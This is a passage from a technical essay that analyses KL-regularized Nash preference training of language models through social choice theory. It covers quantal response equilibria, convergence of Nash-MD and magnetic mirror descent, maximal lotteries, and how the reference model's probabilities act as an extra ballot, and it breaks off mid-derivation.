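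With only two responses, the choice of opponents has no effect. If a share q of people prefers a to b, then P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π) = q − 1/2 for every π. Nash training then gives the same result as the identity version, including its mild treatment of unanimous votes. The results can differ only when there are at least three responses, because people may prefer a to the third response much more often than they prefer b to it, or the reverse.

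Ye and colleagues point out that, under the Bradley-Terry model, the game reduces to reward-based training if the players compete for the log-odds of P instead of P. The log-odds are r(y) − r(z), so the opponent's choice only adds a constant to a player's payoff, and the game splits into two separate reward-maximization problems.

When the players compete for votes, the methods can disagree even if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses whose rewards are 0, log 9 and log 2. Without constraints, always giving the second response is best by both average reward and votes. If the policy must give the first response exactly twice as often as the second, the highest average reward is 0.73, which comes from giving the first two thirds of the time and the second one third. Always giving the third response earns slightly less, 0.69, but wins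 50 of every 99 votes against that mixture. The second response's large reward raises the mixture's average, but it can't win more than one vote per comparison. A KL penalty can act as a softer constraint of this kind, so fitting the preferences perfectly would not make the two training methods equivalent.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In economics, *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) had already used nearly the same equation to describe people who play games imperfectly. In a Nash equilibrium without a penalty, players never choose an inferior option, however small the loss. Laboratory subjects do, and they do so more often when the loss is smaller.

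Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace the idea to experiments on perception. A subject who has to say which of two lights is brighter rarely errs when the difference is large, but is close to guessing when it is small. One can model this by adding a random shock to each perceived brightness and assuming that the subject picks the larger total. In a game, the shocks apply to expected payoffs. If they are independent and follow an extreme-value distribution (a standard choice in statistics), the probability of choosing an option with payoff u(y) is

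e^{u(y)/μ} / Σ_z e^{u(z)/μ}

where μ measures the size of the shocks. This is the *logit* form. The payoffs depend on how often the opponent makes mistakes, and the opponent's mistakes depend on the payoffs in the same way. A *quantal response equilibrium* is a set of choice probabilities consistent with both. Goeree and colleagues stress that players in it react to one another's noise, which can carry the outcome arbitrarily far from a Nash equilibrium in some games.

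When the reference policy is uniform, the regularized equilibrium has the logit form with μ = τ, because the factor π_ref(y) is the same for every response and cancels in the normalization. With n responses, the KL divergence from the uniform policy equals log n minus the policy's entropy, so penalizing the divergence is equivalent to rewarding entropy, a measure of the policy's randomness.

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) calls the solution a quantal response equilibrium for any reference that can produce every response. That stretches the original definition. A non-uniform reference in effect adds τ · log π_ref(y) to each payoff before the shocks are applied, which systematically favors some responses. Goeree and colleagues require shocks that average zero, so they would not count this tilt as noise. Economists also interpret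 the randomness differently. They estimate μ from the behavior of people who are trying to do well and failing, while a developer chooses τ and intends the resulting randomness.

### Finding the fixed point

The equation for π_τ doesn't give an explicit solution, because π_τ appears on both sides. Repeatedly replacing a policy with its best reply converges to π_τ when τ is large, but can cycle when τ is small. This happens with the 23 voters from the first section, whose majorities form a cycle, when the reference is uniform and τ = 0.01. If the starting policy is uniform, the first best reply gives z 81% of the time, the second gives y over 99% of the time, the third gives x 89% of the time, and the fourth gives z almost all the time.

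Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, takes smaller steps. (MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that update probabilities by multiplying them.) Each step, of size s, has two parts. The first pulls the current policy π_t towards the reference by a weighted geometric average:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^{1 − sτ} · π_ref(y)^{sτ}

The second reweights this mixture m_t by the votes that each response wins against it:

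π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · e^{s · P(y ≻ m_t)}

Munos and colleagues prove that

KL(π_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − sτ) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2s²

The first term shrinks the distance to equilibrium by a fixed proportion, and the second is an error that stays small if the steps are small. If the steps shrink at the right rate, the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). At τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance below 0.01 after 80,000 steps. The bound applies to the latest policy, whereas with many older methods for such games, only the average of the policies converges. A developer using those methods would have to store and combine all the past policies, which is impractical for language models.

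*Magnetic mirror descent* comes from Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, who designed it for games such as poker. It uses the current policy itself as the opponent, and a fixed policy, the magnet, attracts each update. With the reference as the magnet, one step is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ [π_t(y) · π_ref(y)^{sτ} · e^{s · P(y ≻ π_t)}]^{1/(1 + sτ)}

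If a step leaves the policy unchanged, the extra powers of π cancel, leaving the equation for π_τ regardless of the step size s. Sokota and colleagues prove that when s is small enough, each step multiplies the divergence from equilibrium by at most 1/(1 + sτ). In the preference game, s = τ is small enough. With τ = 0.1, the divergence therefore at least halves every 70 steps, which is a much stronger guarantee than Nash-MD's.

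Munos and colleagues write in an appendix to the Nash-MD paper that they do not expect a policy playing against itself to settle at the equilibrium, even in the tabular setting. This result shows that it can, because magnetic mirror descent is such self-play, apart from a rescaled step size. The penalty is essential, since without it plain gradient methods for such games can cycle forever.

For a language model, developers can only approximate these steps, using gradient updates on sampled responses. Munos and colleagues mix the policy and the reference one word fragment at a time and treat the mixing weight as a separate setting. A weight of 0 gives self-play, while a weight of 1 makes the reference the permanent opponent, which turns the target into the identity version with D = π_ref. They trained models to summarize online posts and used a larger model, PaLM 2, to judge the summaries.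 Models trained with weights between 0.125 and 0.375 did best. The model with weight 1 beat the reference in 94% of comparisons but beat an ordinary RLHF model in only 15%. Munos and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration that the method can run, and warn against using it to rank Nash training against RLHF, because the two relied on different learned models.

### As τ falls, a maximal lottery

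The inequality for rivals shows what happens when the penalty becomes small. Dropping the term τ · KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref), which is never negative, leaves

P(π_τ ≻ π′) ≥ 1/2 − τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

Suppose the reference gives every response at least probability m > 0. No policy can have a divergence above log(1/m), so no rival can win more than 1/2 + τ · log(1/m) of the votes against π_τ. As τ approaches zero, this bound approaches one half, so any policy that π_τ approaches must be a maximal lottery. If there is only one maximal lottery, π_τ converges to it. If there are several, the reference helps to determine which one π_τ approaches, as the next section explains. If the reference gives some responses probability zero, it excludes them, and the result is a maximal lottery among the rest.

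McKelvey and Palfrey had proved the corresponding result for the logit form, that quantal response equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* reports a test on an electorate identical to the five voters used here, with three colors as the responses. A small language model trained with a self-play method on 2,048 sampled comparisons gave the Condorcet winner almost every time, while one trained with RLHF on the same comparisons almost always gave the Borda winner.

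The rarer the rival's responses are under the reference, the smaller τ has to be. If m is 1%, then log(1/m) is 4.6, and at τ = 0.01 no rival can win more than 54.6% of the votes. Whole paragraphs of text are far rarer than that. Ye and colleagues measured an average KL divergence of 456 between two of Google's Gemma models, with seven and two billion parameters. If the smaller model is the reference and the larger one is the rival, the slack at τ = 0.01 is about 4.6, but a vote share can't exceed 1. The inequality then guarantees nothing against such a rival, though the policy might still do well.

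### As τ grows, a slight tilt in Borda order

With a very large τ, the policy barely moves from the reference. Because P lies between 0 and 1, the exponent P(y ≻ π)/τ varies by at most 1/τ across responses. So π_τ differs from π_ref by a relative amount of order 1/τ, and P(y ≻ π_τ) is close to P(y ≻ π_ref). Substituting this into the fixed-point equation and using e^t ≈ 1 + t for small t gives

π_τ(y)/π_ref(y) ≈ 1 + (P(y ≻ π_ref) − 1/2)/τ

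with an error of order 1/τ². The one half comes from the normalization, since the average of P(y ≻ π_ref) over responses drawn from the reference is P(π_ref ≻ π_ref).

P(y ≻ π_ref) is the Borda score of y when its opponents are drawn from the reference. A heavily penalized Nash policy therefore boosts responses in the same order as reward-based training would on comparisons between responses drawn from the reference. In the five-voter example with a uniform reference and τ = 1, the approximate boosts are 1.13 for b, 1.07 for a and 0.80 for c, and the exact boosts are 1.11, 1.08 and 0.81.

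Changing the penalty thus moves Nash training between two classical rules. At small τ the policy can equal the maximal lottery, but at large τ it stays close to the reference, and the Borda order determines only the direction of a small adjustment.

### Where the five voters change their answer

Somewhere between the two limits, the preferred response in the five-voter example must switch from Condorcet's a to Borda's b. With a uniform reference we can find the exact point. Against any policy π, the five voters' rankings give

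P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π) = 0.1 − 0.5 · π(c)

This is the condition from the previous section with π(c) in place of D(c). Response b gets the larger boost only while the policy produces the clumsy response c more than a fifth of the time.

If a and b are equally likely, then π(c) = 0.2 and the policy must be (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Against this policy a and b each win 56% of the votes and c wins 26%. For c to be half as likely as the others, the fixed-point equation requires e^{0.3/τ} = 2, so

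τ = 0.3/log 2 ≈ 0.433

No other τ produces a tie, and π_τ changes continuously with τ, so the leading response changes exactly once. The two limits show that a leads below 0.433 and b leads above it. The next table compares the equilibrium with the identity version, whose opponents stay uniform.

| τ | Nash: a | Nash: b | Nash: c | Identity: a | Identity: b | Identity: c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
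| 1 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.433 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.84 | almost 0 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | almost 0 |

At τ = 1 the methods nearly agree, but by τ = 0.1 they give almost opposite answers from the same votes and the same reference. McKelvey and Palfrey's reading of the equation explains the difference. Response b does well against opponents who often choose c by mistake, because all five voters prefer b to c and only three prefer a to c. As τ falls, both players make that mistake less often, so b loses this advantage. In the identity version, the opponent still gives c a third of the time, however rarely the trained policy does.

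Borda's lead in the Nash columns is tiny, peaking at about 1.3 percentage points near τ = 0.9. It shrinks for larger τ as all the probabilities return to one third.

The switch also depends on the reference. Response c always wins fewer votes than a or b, so training always lowers its probability. If the reference gives c a probability of at most one fifth, π(c) stays below one fifth and a gets the larger boost at every τ. The earlier reference put only 5% on c, so regularized Nash training boosts a most there, whereas reward-based training on uniformly drawn pairs boosted b most.

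In the cycle among the 23 voters, the most likely response also changes with τ. With a uniform reference, it is the Borda winner z when τ is above 0.227, and y, as in the maximal lottery, when τ is below 0.227. At τ = 0.227, the equilibrium gives y and z probability 4/11 each and x 3/11. At τ = 0.01, the probabilities of x, y and z are 0.21, 0.65 and 0.14, close to the maximal lottery's 0.27, 0.64 and 0.09.

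## In what sense does the reference model vote?

Part of the KL penalty has the same form as an extra ballot in the preference game. The rest rewards randomness and does not depend on the reference model. Separating the two lets us compare the reference model's ballot with a person's.

### An extra ballot and a pull towards randomness

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, so the penalty splits into two terms:

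−τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ · H(π) + τ · Σ_y π(y) · log π_ref(y)

Here H(π) = −Σ_y π(y) · log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which is largest when all responses are equally likely. Putting both players' penalties into the preference game and collecting terms gives

V(π, π′) = Σ_a Σ_b π(a) · π′(b) · [P(a ≻ b) + τ · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b))] + τ · H(π) − τ · H(π′)

Response a's score against response b is its share of the human votes plus a bonus of τ · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)), which is negative if the reference favors b. The reference votes through this bonus, since the entropy terms would be the same for any reference. Reward-based training splits the same way. It maximizes the average of r(y) + τ · log π_ref(y), plus τ times the entropy.

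The example with five voters, whose Condorcet winner is a, can show the two effects separately. Suppose the reference gives a, b and c probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, and τ = 0.1. The reference's ballot then favors b over a by 0.1 · log 8, or 0.21, while the people's votes favor a over b by only 0.1, since a's share is 0.6 and an even split would be 0.5.

| What Nash training includes | a | b | c |
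|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Votes and entropy | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Votes and the reference's ballot | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes and both (the KL penalty) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.002 |

The reference model's ballot alone defeats the Condorcet winner, a, outright and adds no randomness. Entropy alone leaves a with the highest probability but gives some probability to the other alternatives. A uniform reference's ballot favors no alternative, so the tables for uniform references in the previous section showed the effect of entropy alone.

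The two effects need not have the same strength. If the ballot has weight w and the entropy has weight h, the equilibrium satisfies π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^{w/h} · e^{P(y ≻ π)/h}, and the KL penalty is the case w = h = τ. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) treats the reference's influence as a bias and tries the case w = 0, h = 1 for reward-based training. In theory, the policy is then proportional to e^{r(y)}, which reproduces the vote shares exactly when there are two responses.

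In practice, the models that Xiao and colleagues trained without the KL penalty stopped writing natural text. They measured perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to each successive fragment of a text. The perplexity of a small model, OPT-1.3B, was 2,344 without the penalty and about 7 with it. The larger Llama-2-7B was less affected, at 7.2 without the penalty and 5.5 with it. They attribute this to the fact that almost all possible strings are meaningless and the reward model is unreliable on them. An entropy term alone rewards the policy for spreading probability over all of these strings.

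They repaired this by restoring the reference for responses to which it gives very little probability and keeping pure entropy for the rest. The repaired version came closer to the reward model's preferences than ordinary RLHF did, by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B, on a divergence measure of their own. The reference's vote can therefore exclude gibberish, which human votes can't do because nobody asks annotators to compare millions of meaningless strings. This is a good reason to let the reference exclude gibberish, but a much weaker reason to let it influence the choice between two sensible answers.

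### How much the ballot weighs

When there are two responses, a and b, a unanimous vote for a adds only 1/(2τ) to its log-odds under Nash training, which is 5 at τ = 0.1. So if the reference model gives b more than e⁵ (about 148) times the probability of a, b remains the more likely answer even though everyone prefers a.

More generally, suppose b is R times as likely as a under the reference model. Then a overtakes b in Nash training only if the share q of people who prefer a exceeds 1/2 + τ · log R. In reward-based training the condition is logit(q) > τ · log R, which a large enough majority can always meet. The table gives the majority required for a to overtake b at τ = 0.1.

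| Reference odds for b | Nash training | Reward-based training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 57% | 52% |
| 9 to 1 | 72% | 55% |
| 99 to 1 | 96% | 61% |
| 1,000 to 1 | impossible | 67% |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | impossible | 80% |

When there are other responses besides a and b, votes can move the log-odds of a against b by at most 1/τ. The shift approaches this limit only when people prefer a to nearly every response the policy generates and prefer nearly all of those responses to b. So at τ = 0.1, votes cannot reverse a reference model's preference for b if its odds exceed e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

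We can also express the reference's ballot as a number of people. In an electorate of N, each person's vote shifts P(a ≻ b) by 1/(2N) away from an even split. The reference's ballot shifts the payoff by τ · log R, so it equals the votes of 2Nτ · log R people. At τ = 0.1, a reference that gives b twice the probability of a has the weight of 139 people in an electorate of 1,000, and 139,000 in an electorate of a million. Asking more people makes the estimate of P more accurate, but it doesn't give their combined vote more weight against the reference, because the votes are averaged.

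Unlike a person's ballot, the reference's ballot also records the strength of a preference. A person can only prefer b to a, whereas the reference can favor b by 2 to 1 or by a billion to 1. Vojnović shows how much this can matter with an example of a network of three models, each with its own rewards. One model has a quarter of the influence and favors a response by 6 units of reward, while the other two favor a rival response by 1 unit. If the size of the rewards counts, the first model wins by 1.5 (0.25 × 6) to 0.75 (0.75 × 1). If only the resulting comparisons count, it contributes at most 0.125 (0.25 × 0.5) and loses to the others' 0.17 (0.75 × 0.23). Nash training counts only comparisons from people, but it counts the strength of the reference's preferences.

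The thresholds of 148 and 22,000 are very low for ordinary text. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its fragments, so its log-probability falls steadily with length. If each further fragment has a probability of one half, eight extra fragments lower the log-probability by 5.5, which is more than a unanimous vote can offset at τ = 0.1. At the perplexity of 5.5 that Xiao and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B, three extra fragments are enough to exceed that limit. Responses of equal length can also differ greatly in probability. If two responses have 200 fragments each, and the fragments of one are on average 3% more probable, that response is about 370 times more probable as a whole.

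Xiao and colleagues observed this directly in the same experiments. They generated two responses to each prompt and computed one response's share of the pair's combined reference probability. That share was very often close to 0 or 1, whereas the shares implied by the reward model were spread widely in between. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in response length cause the extreme shares.

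These figures compare single wordings, however, and the reference model can have an overwhelming influence on phrasing but only a moderate one on what the answer recommends. Suppose that people care only about substance, so that all the ways of saying "don't lend it" get the same votes. Summing the equilibrium equation over those wordings gives an equation of the same form for the substance, with their total reference probability in place of π_ref. If 70% of the reference model's answers say "lend it" and 30% say "don't", the reference odds for lending are only 2.3 to 1, however improbable each wording is, and a majority of 59% can overturn them at τ = 0.1.

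If the reference gives a response zero probability, its ballot is infinitely negative, which is a veto at every positive τ. Language models almost never give a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the reference can make a response very unlikely but rarely rules it out. Nash training can multiply a response's reference probability by at most e^{1/τ}, because the votes for a response lie between 0 and 1. At τ = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a trillion therefore stays below one in 40 million, however strongly people prefer it.

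### When support for one response helps another

In reward-based training with a fixed comparison distribution, raising the reference probability of b always helps b and reduces the probabilities of all other responses by the same proportion. The effect is less straightforward in Nash training, because b also becomes a more frequent opponent, which helps the responses that beat it.

The effect is easiest to see in a cycle. Suppose that everyone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. With a uniform reference, each response gets a probability of one third. With a reference that gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.346, 0.604 and 0.050, the equilibrium at τ = 0.1 is (0.50, 0.25, 0.25). People with consistent rankings could not all vote this way, but three equal groups with the rankings abc, bca and cab would produce the same cycle with two-thirds majorities, and the same equilibria at τ = 1/30.

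We can check this by computing the votes that each response wins against the equilibrium policy:

- a: 0.50 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 1 + 0.25 · 0 = 0.5
- b: 0.50 · 0 + 0.25 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 1 = 0.375
- c: 0.50 · 1 + 0.25 · 0 + 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.625

Multiplying the reference probabilities by e^5, e^3.75 and e^6.25 gives numbers in the ratio 2 : 1 : 1, as required. Option b, which has the highest reference probability, ends up with a lower probability than it would have had under a uniform reference.

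Part of b's loss comes from the low probability the reference gives c, the only response that b beats. But the result is similar when the reference gives b most of the probability and splits the rest equally between a and c. A reference of (0.07, 0.86, 0.07) gives an equilibrium of about (0.44, 0.40, 0.16), so a ends up more probable than b even though the reference made b about 12 times as probable as a. Solving the equation to first order around the uniform reference shows that, at τ = 0.1, adding a little to b's reference log-probability raises a's final probability twice as much as b's. Adding the same amount to c's would raise b's final probability more.

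Reward-based training on uniformly drawn pairs would leave b at 60%, because the three Borda scores are equal.

### The reference breaks ties, even as the penalty vanishes

The weight of the reference model's ballot is proportional to τ, but the reference can still affect the outcome as τ approaches zero. When there is more than one maximal lottery, the reference determines which one the equilibrium approaches.

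To prove this, let p be any maximal lottery. Taking logarithms in the equation for the equilibrium π_τ gives

log(π_τ(y)/π_ref(y)) = P(y ≻ π_τ)/τ − log Z

where Z is the normalizing sum. Average both sides over responses drawn from p, then over responses drawn from π_τ, and subtract the second result from the first. Z drops out, leaving

KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π_τ) − KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) = [P(p ≻ π_τ) − 1/2]/τ

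The right side cannot be negative, because a maximal lottery gets at least half the votes against any policy. Therefore

KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) ≤ KL(p ‖ π_ref) − KL(p ‖ π_τ)

At every τ, then, the equilibrium is at least as close to the reference as every maximal lottery is. (If p uses a response that the reference excludes, its divergence is infinite and the claim is trivial.)

The previous section showed that π_τ can only approach maximal lotteries as τ goes to zero, provided the reference gives every response some probability. By the inequality, the one it approaches is the closest to the reference in KL divergence. This closest lottery is unique because any mixture of maximal lotteries is also maximal and KL divergence is strictly convex.

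For example, suppose that people are evenly split between a and b and that both beat c. Every mixture of a and b is then a maximal lottery. If the reference is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the limit is (0.25, 0.75, 0), which keeps the reference's ratio of a to b. The limit is the same even if a beats c by more than b does. In that case, reward-based training on uniformly drawn pairs would give a all the probability in the limit.

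Exact ties are rare in large electorates, but at a positive τ the reference also decides close votes. Of two responses, the one the reference favors wins whenever people's preference for the other is smaller than τ · log R. People are probably split almost evenly between most paraphrases of an answer, so the wording of a trained model's answers may depend much more on the reference than on the voters.

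Game theorists know this use of a penalty well. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) lists selecting among equilibria as a standard purpose of regularization, and mentions a program for the board game Diplomacy whose designers used a KL penalty to keep its strategies close to recorded human play. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) notes that such a penalty changes a game's equilibrium in a way that depends on the reference strategy, and that gradually reducing the penalty leads back to an equilibrium of the original game.

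### Several references

Developers can penalize a policy for departing from several references at once, with weights α_i that add up to one. Since the entropy of π appears in every penalty, only the logarithms of the references need averaging:

Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ π_i) = KL(π ‖ π̄) + constant, where π̄(y) ∝ Π_i π_i(y)^{α_i}

The references therefore act as a single reference, their weighted geometric mean, and its ballot is the weighted average of their ballots. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) derived this solution for reward-based training, for which earlier work had only an approximation. The identity depends only on the penalty, so it also applies to Nash training.

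Statisticians call this way of combining probabilities *logarithmic pooling*, as opposed to *linear pooling*, which averages the probabilities themselves. The two differ greatly when one reference is very confident. If one reference gives a response a probability of 99.9% and another gives it 10%, linear pooling with equal weights gives it 55%, while logarithmic pooling gives it 91%. Under logarithmic pooling, there is no limit to how much a reference's confidence can count against the other references, just as there is no limit to how much it can count against the people's preferences.

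Each reference also has a veto, because the geometric mean gives zero probability to any response that even one reference gives zero probability. Aminian and colleagues compare this with the *forward* KL penalty, KL(π_ref ‖ π), which measures the divergence in the opposite direction. It combines the references by linear pooling, and it is infinite if the policy drops a response that any reference uses. Each reference can therefore force the policy to keep a response, rather than exclude one as under the usual penalty. Xiao and colleagues showed that the reference's influence persists across a broad family of divergences that includes both directions of KL.

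In reward-based training, logarithmic pooling gives the same policy whether developers pool the references before training or train from each reference separately and pool the resulting policies, provided they use the same rewards and the same τ throughout. The factor e^{r(y)/τ} is common to all the trained policies, and pooling leaves it unchanged because the weights add up to one. This equivalence doesn't hold in Nash training, because policies with different references face different opponents.

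The models in Vojnović's networks pool their policies logarithmically when each is penalized for departing from its neighbors. They pool them linearly when each competes against its neighbors, because drawing an opponent at random is the same as facing a mixture of its neighbors' policies. When several responses tie for the highest weighted reward, a logarithmic pool of the models' starting policies helps break the tie.

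Vojnović also shows that a fixed reference can have a lasting influence. In one example, two models keep adjusting, and each gives a frozen third model a fifth of the weight in its reference. The frozen model favors one response by 6 in log-odds, while the other two models have rewards that favor a rival response by 1. Repeated adjustment multiplies the effect of those rewards by five, but the resulting 5 is still less than the frozen model's 6. Wherever they start, both adjusting models end up giving 71% probability to the frozen model's preferred response and 26% to the rival.

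### A prior, a status quo or an agenda setter?

Treating the reference model as a voter is algebraically exact, but that doesn't explain why anything other than a person should have a ballot. Three familiar roles could justify giving it one, and each fits some of the facts.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and normalizes the result. The formula for reward-based training, π_ref(y) · e^{r(y)/τ}/Z, does the same if e^{r(y)/τ} is treated as the likelihood. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that the same proof underlies variational inference, a standard method for approximating Bayesian results.

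Korbak and colleagues think the main advantage of the Bayesian view is that it explains the penalty. Without the penalty, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly, and they don't think anyone wants a language model like that. On the Bayesian view, the penalty helps define the target, and developers can decide what the target should be before they decide how to reach it. Korbak and colleagues admit that the view gives little guidance on choosing settings, which would include τ.

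The comparison fails as evidence accumulates. In ordinary Bayesian inference, each new observation multiplies the likelihood, so enough data will overwhelm any nonzero prior. In preference training, the exponent is an average or a fitted reward, which stops growing once the estimates are accurate. A developer would have to lower τ in proportion to 1/N to match a Bayesian who treats each of N people as a separate observation. Keeping τ at 0.1 is like updating on ten people, however many actually voted.

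Nash training departs further from Bayes' rule because its "likelihood" e^{P(y ≻ π)/τ} depends on the final policy. Under Bayes' rule, doubling the prior odds of b against a doubles the final odds. In the cycle above, the final policy favored a over b even though the reference favored b over a by 12 to 1.

The reference can instead stand for the status quo, which people may change only by a sufficient majority. This fits one of Munos and colleagues' reasons for the penalty, that developers may need to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. It also fits the table of required majorities. Many constitutions require two thirds for an amendment, and Nash training at τ = 0.1 requires 72% to overturn the reference's 9-to-1 odds. But a constitution's threshold is set openly and applies to every amendment, whereas this one varies between pairs of responses because it depends on the reference's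 odds, which nobody chose for this purpose. The safety argument also covers only behavior that someone has tested. Xiao and colleagues object that the reference has not yet been aligned with people's preferences, so there is little reason to defer to it on questions that divide them.

In an experiment with DPO, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found the kind of inertia this reading predicts. For *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, they took survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, and fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on different mixtures of the two parties' answers. The resulting models ranged from wholly Republican to almost wholly Democratic. The researchers then trained each copy further on new mixtures.

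With DPO, a balanced mixture left the copies close to where they had started, and the more a copy initially leaned to one side, the larger the opposing majority needed to bring it back to the middle. Both results match the two-response formula, in which an even vote adds nothing to the log-odds and the required majority grows with log R. Plain fine-tuning on example answers, which has no KL penalty, brought every copy back to the middle with a mixture between 40% and 60%. The contrast suggests that the starting weights alone don't explain the inertia, but the two methods also learn from different signals, so we can't attribute all of it to the reference.

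When the reference model generates the responses that annotators compare, it also sets the agenda, like a committee chair who decides which motions come to a vote. Annotators can't vote for a response they never see, and if its reference probability is one in a million, the chance that it appears among even 100,000 responses to the same prompt is under 10%. In practice, annotators would see far fewer responses than that. This agenda-setting power is separate from the reference's vote, so a developer could reduce it without changing τ by having people or other models write some of the responses.

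All three readings leave out the people who shaped the reference's probabilities by writing and selecting its training text. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same base models on two public datasets and tracked the positions the models took on political questions. WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, raised one model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points. Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by one point and of a supportive answer by 15. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat had this effect because the earlier chatbot tended to give neutral answers. If so, using a reference trained on WildChat gives the choices of another system's developers a weight that no annotator has.

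Bhatia and colleagues also found that preference training on a standard dataset did little to change these positions. Their main explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in the dataset expressed nearly the same values, which would mean that the annotators hardly voted on these questions, rather than that the reference model outvoted them. SimPO, which has no reference model, moved the positions somewhat further than DPO or the usual form of RLHF, but only modestly. When Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset whose answers did differ in values, preference training could change the model's positions.

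The voting analogy is imperfect because a person who votes for b over a thinks b is the better answer, whereas the reference model gives b more probability because similar text was more common in its training data, or because b is shorter. A careful but unusual answer is therefore penalized for being unusual. The reference model's probabilities rank the answers and affect the result as a vote would, but they reflect a judgment about quality only insofar as the people who wrote and selected the training data favored good answers.

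The exact ballot may also matter little in practice. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a certain distance from the reference. Stopping early also favors the starting model, but not necessarily by τ · log(π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)), because the result depends on the path training takes.

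## Does the regularized rule respect agreement, majorities and honest votes?

Social choice theorists wrote their axioms for rules whose only input is votes. The regularized rule also uses a reference model, so an axiom can apply either to the policy's final probabilities or to the boosts, which isolate what the votes changed. Dai and Fleisig similarly adjusted unanimity, consistency and Condorcet consistency when they restated them for RLHF. They applied the axioms to the scores of arbitrary responses instead of to a single winner, and suggested that very small preferences may matter less than reward differences above some margin. In the tabular setting, unanimity fails for the final probabilities but holds for the boosts.

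### When everyone prefers one response

Suppose everyone prefers a to b, and each person has a consistent ranking. Anyone who prefers b to some third response z then also prefers a to z, so P(a ≻ z) is at least P(b ≻ z). When the opponent is a, response a gets half the votes and b gets none. When the opponent is b, response a gets all the votes and b gets half. So for any policy π,

P(a ≻ π) − P(b ≻ π) ≥ (π(a) + π(b))/2

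Nash training therefore boosts a more than b at every τ, for any reference that can produce both. With D in place of π, the same inequality shows that a has the higher Borda score, so reward-based training also boosts a more. (Reward models that share parameters between responses can break even this guarantee.)

The final probabilities can still favor b, because a reference that prefers b strongly enough outweighs a unanimous vote. The strict Pareto axiom, which gives b probability zero, fails in Nash training at every positive τ. But the failure is small when the reference is neutral between the two responses or favors a. Let m = π(a) + π(b). The inequality then makes a at least e^{m/(2τ)} times as likely as b, so

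π(b) ≤ m / (1 + e^{m/(2τ)})

The right side is at most about 0.56τ, which it reaches when m is about 2.56τ. At τ = 0.1, b can't get more than 5.6%. In the five-voter example, all five voters prefer b to c, but c still gets 5% with a uniform reference, which is close to this limit.

A unanimous preference has no fixed weight under Nash training, and it counts least when a third response dominates. In the same example at τ = 0.01, the Condorcet winner a takes nearly all the probability, and b and c get about one in 22,000 each. Because b and c are rarely compared with each other, the unanimous preference for b makes it less than half a percent more likely than c. If the reference had made c 1% more likely than b, c would have stayed ahead. Reward-based training keeps comparing both with responses from D, so at this τ it multiplies the odds of b against c by e^155. The difference hardly affects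 what users see, since both responses are so rare under Nash training.

The usual unanimity axiom for randomized rules is narrower. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) defines it as requiring only that the rule choose a response with probability one if everyone ranks it first. Reward-based training satisfies this axiom at every τ, because a response that never loses has an infinite fitted reward, but Nash training violates it at every τ. Whether that counts against Nash training depends on what the penalty is for. A developer who wants the reference to guard against gibberish or errors in the data may not want a unanimous sample of annotators to override it completely.

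### When a majority prefers one response

Condorcet consistency requires a rule to give probability one to a response that beats every other, called the Condorcet winner. Nash training with a positive τ fails this requirement because every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability. The Condorcet winner may not even be the most likely response. In a five-voter example with a uniform reference, response b becomes more likely than the Condorcet winner once τ exceeds 0.433. If the reference favors b, this happens at a smaller τ.

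The Condorcet winner does always gain, however. Taking logarithms in the equilibrium equation and averaging over the policy's own responses gives the normalizing constant, and substituting it back gives

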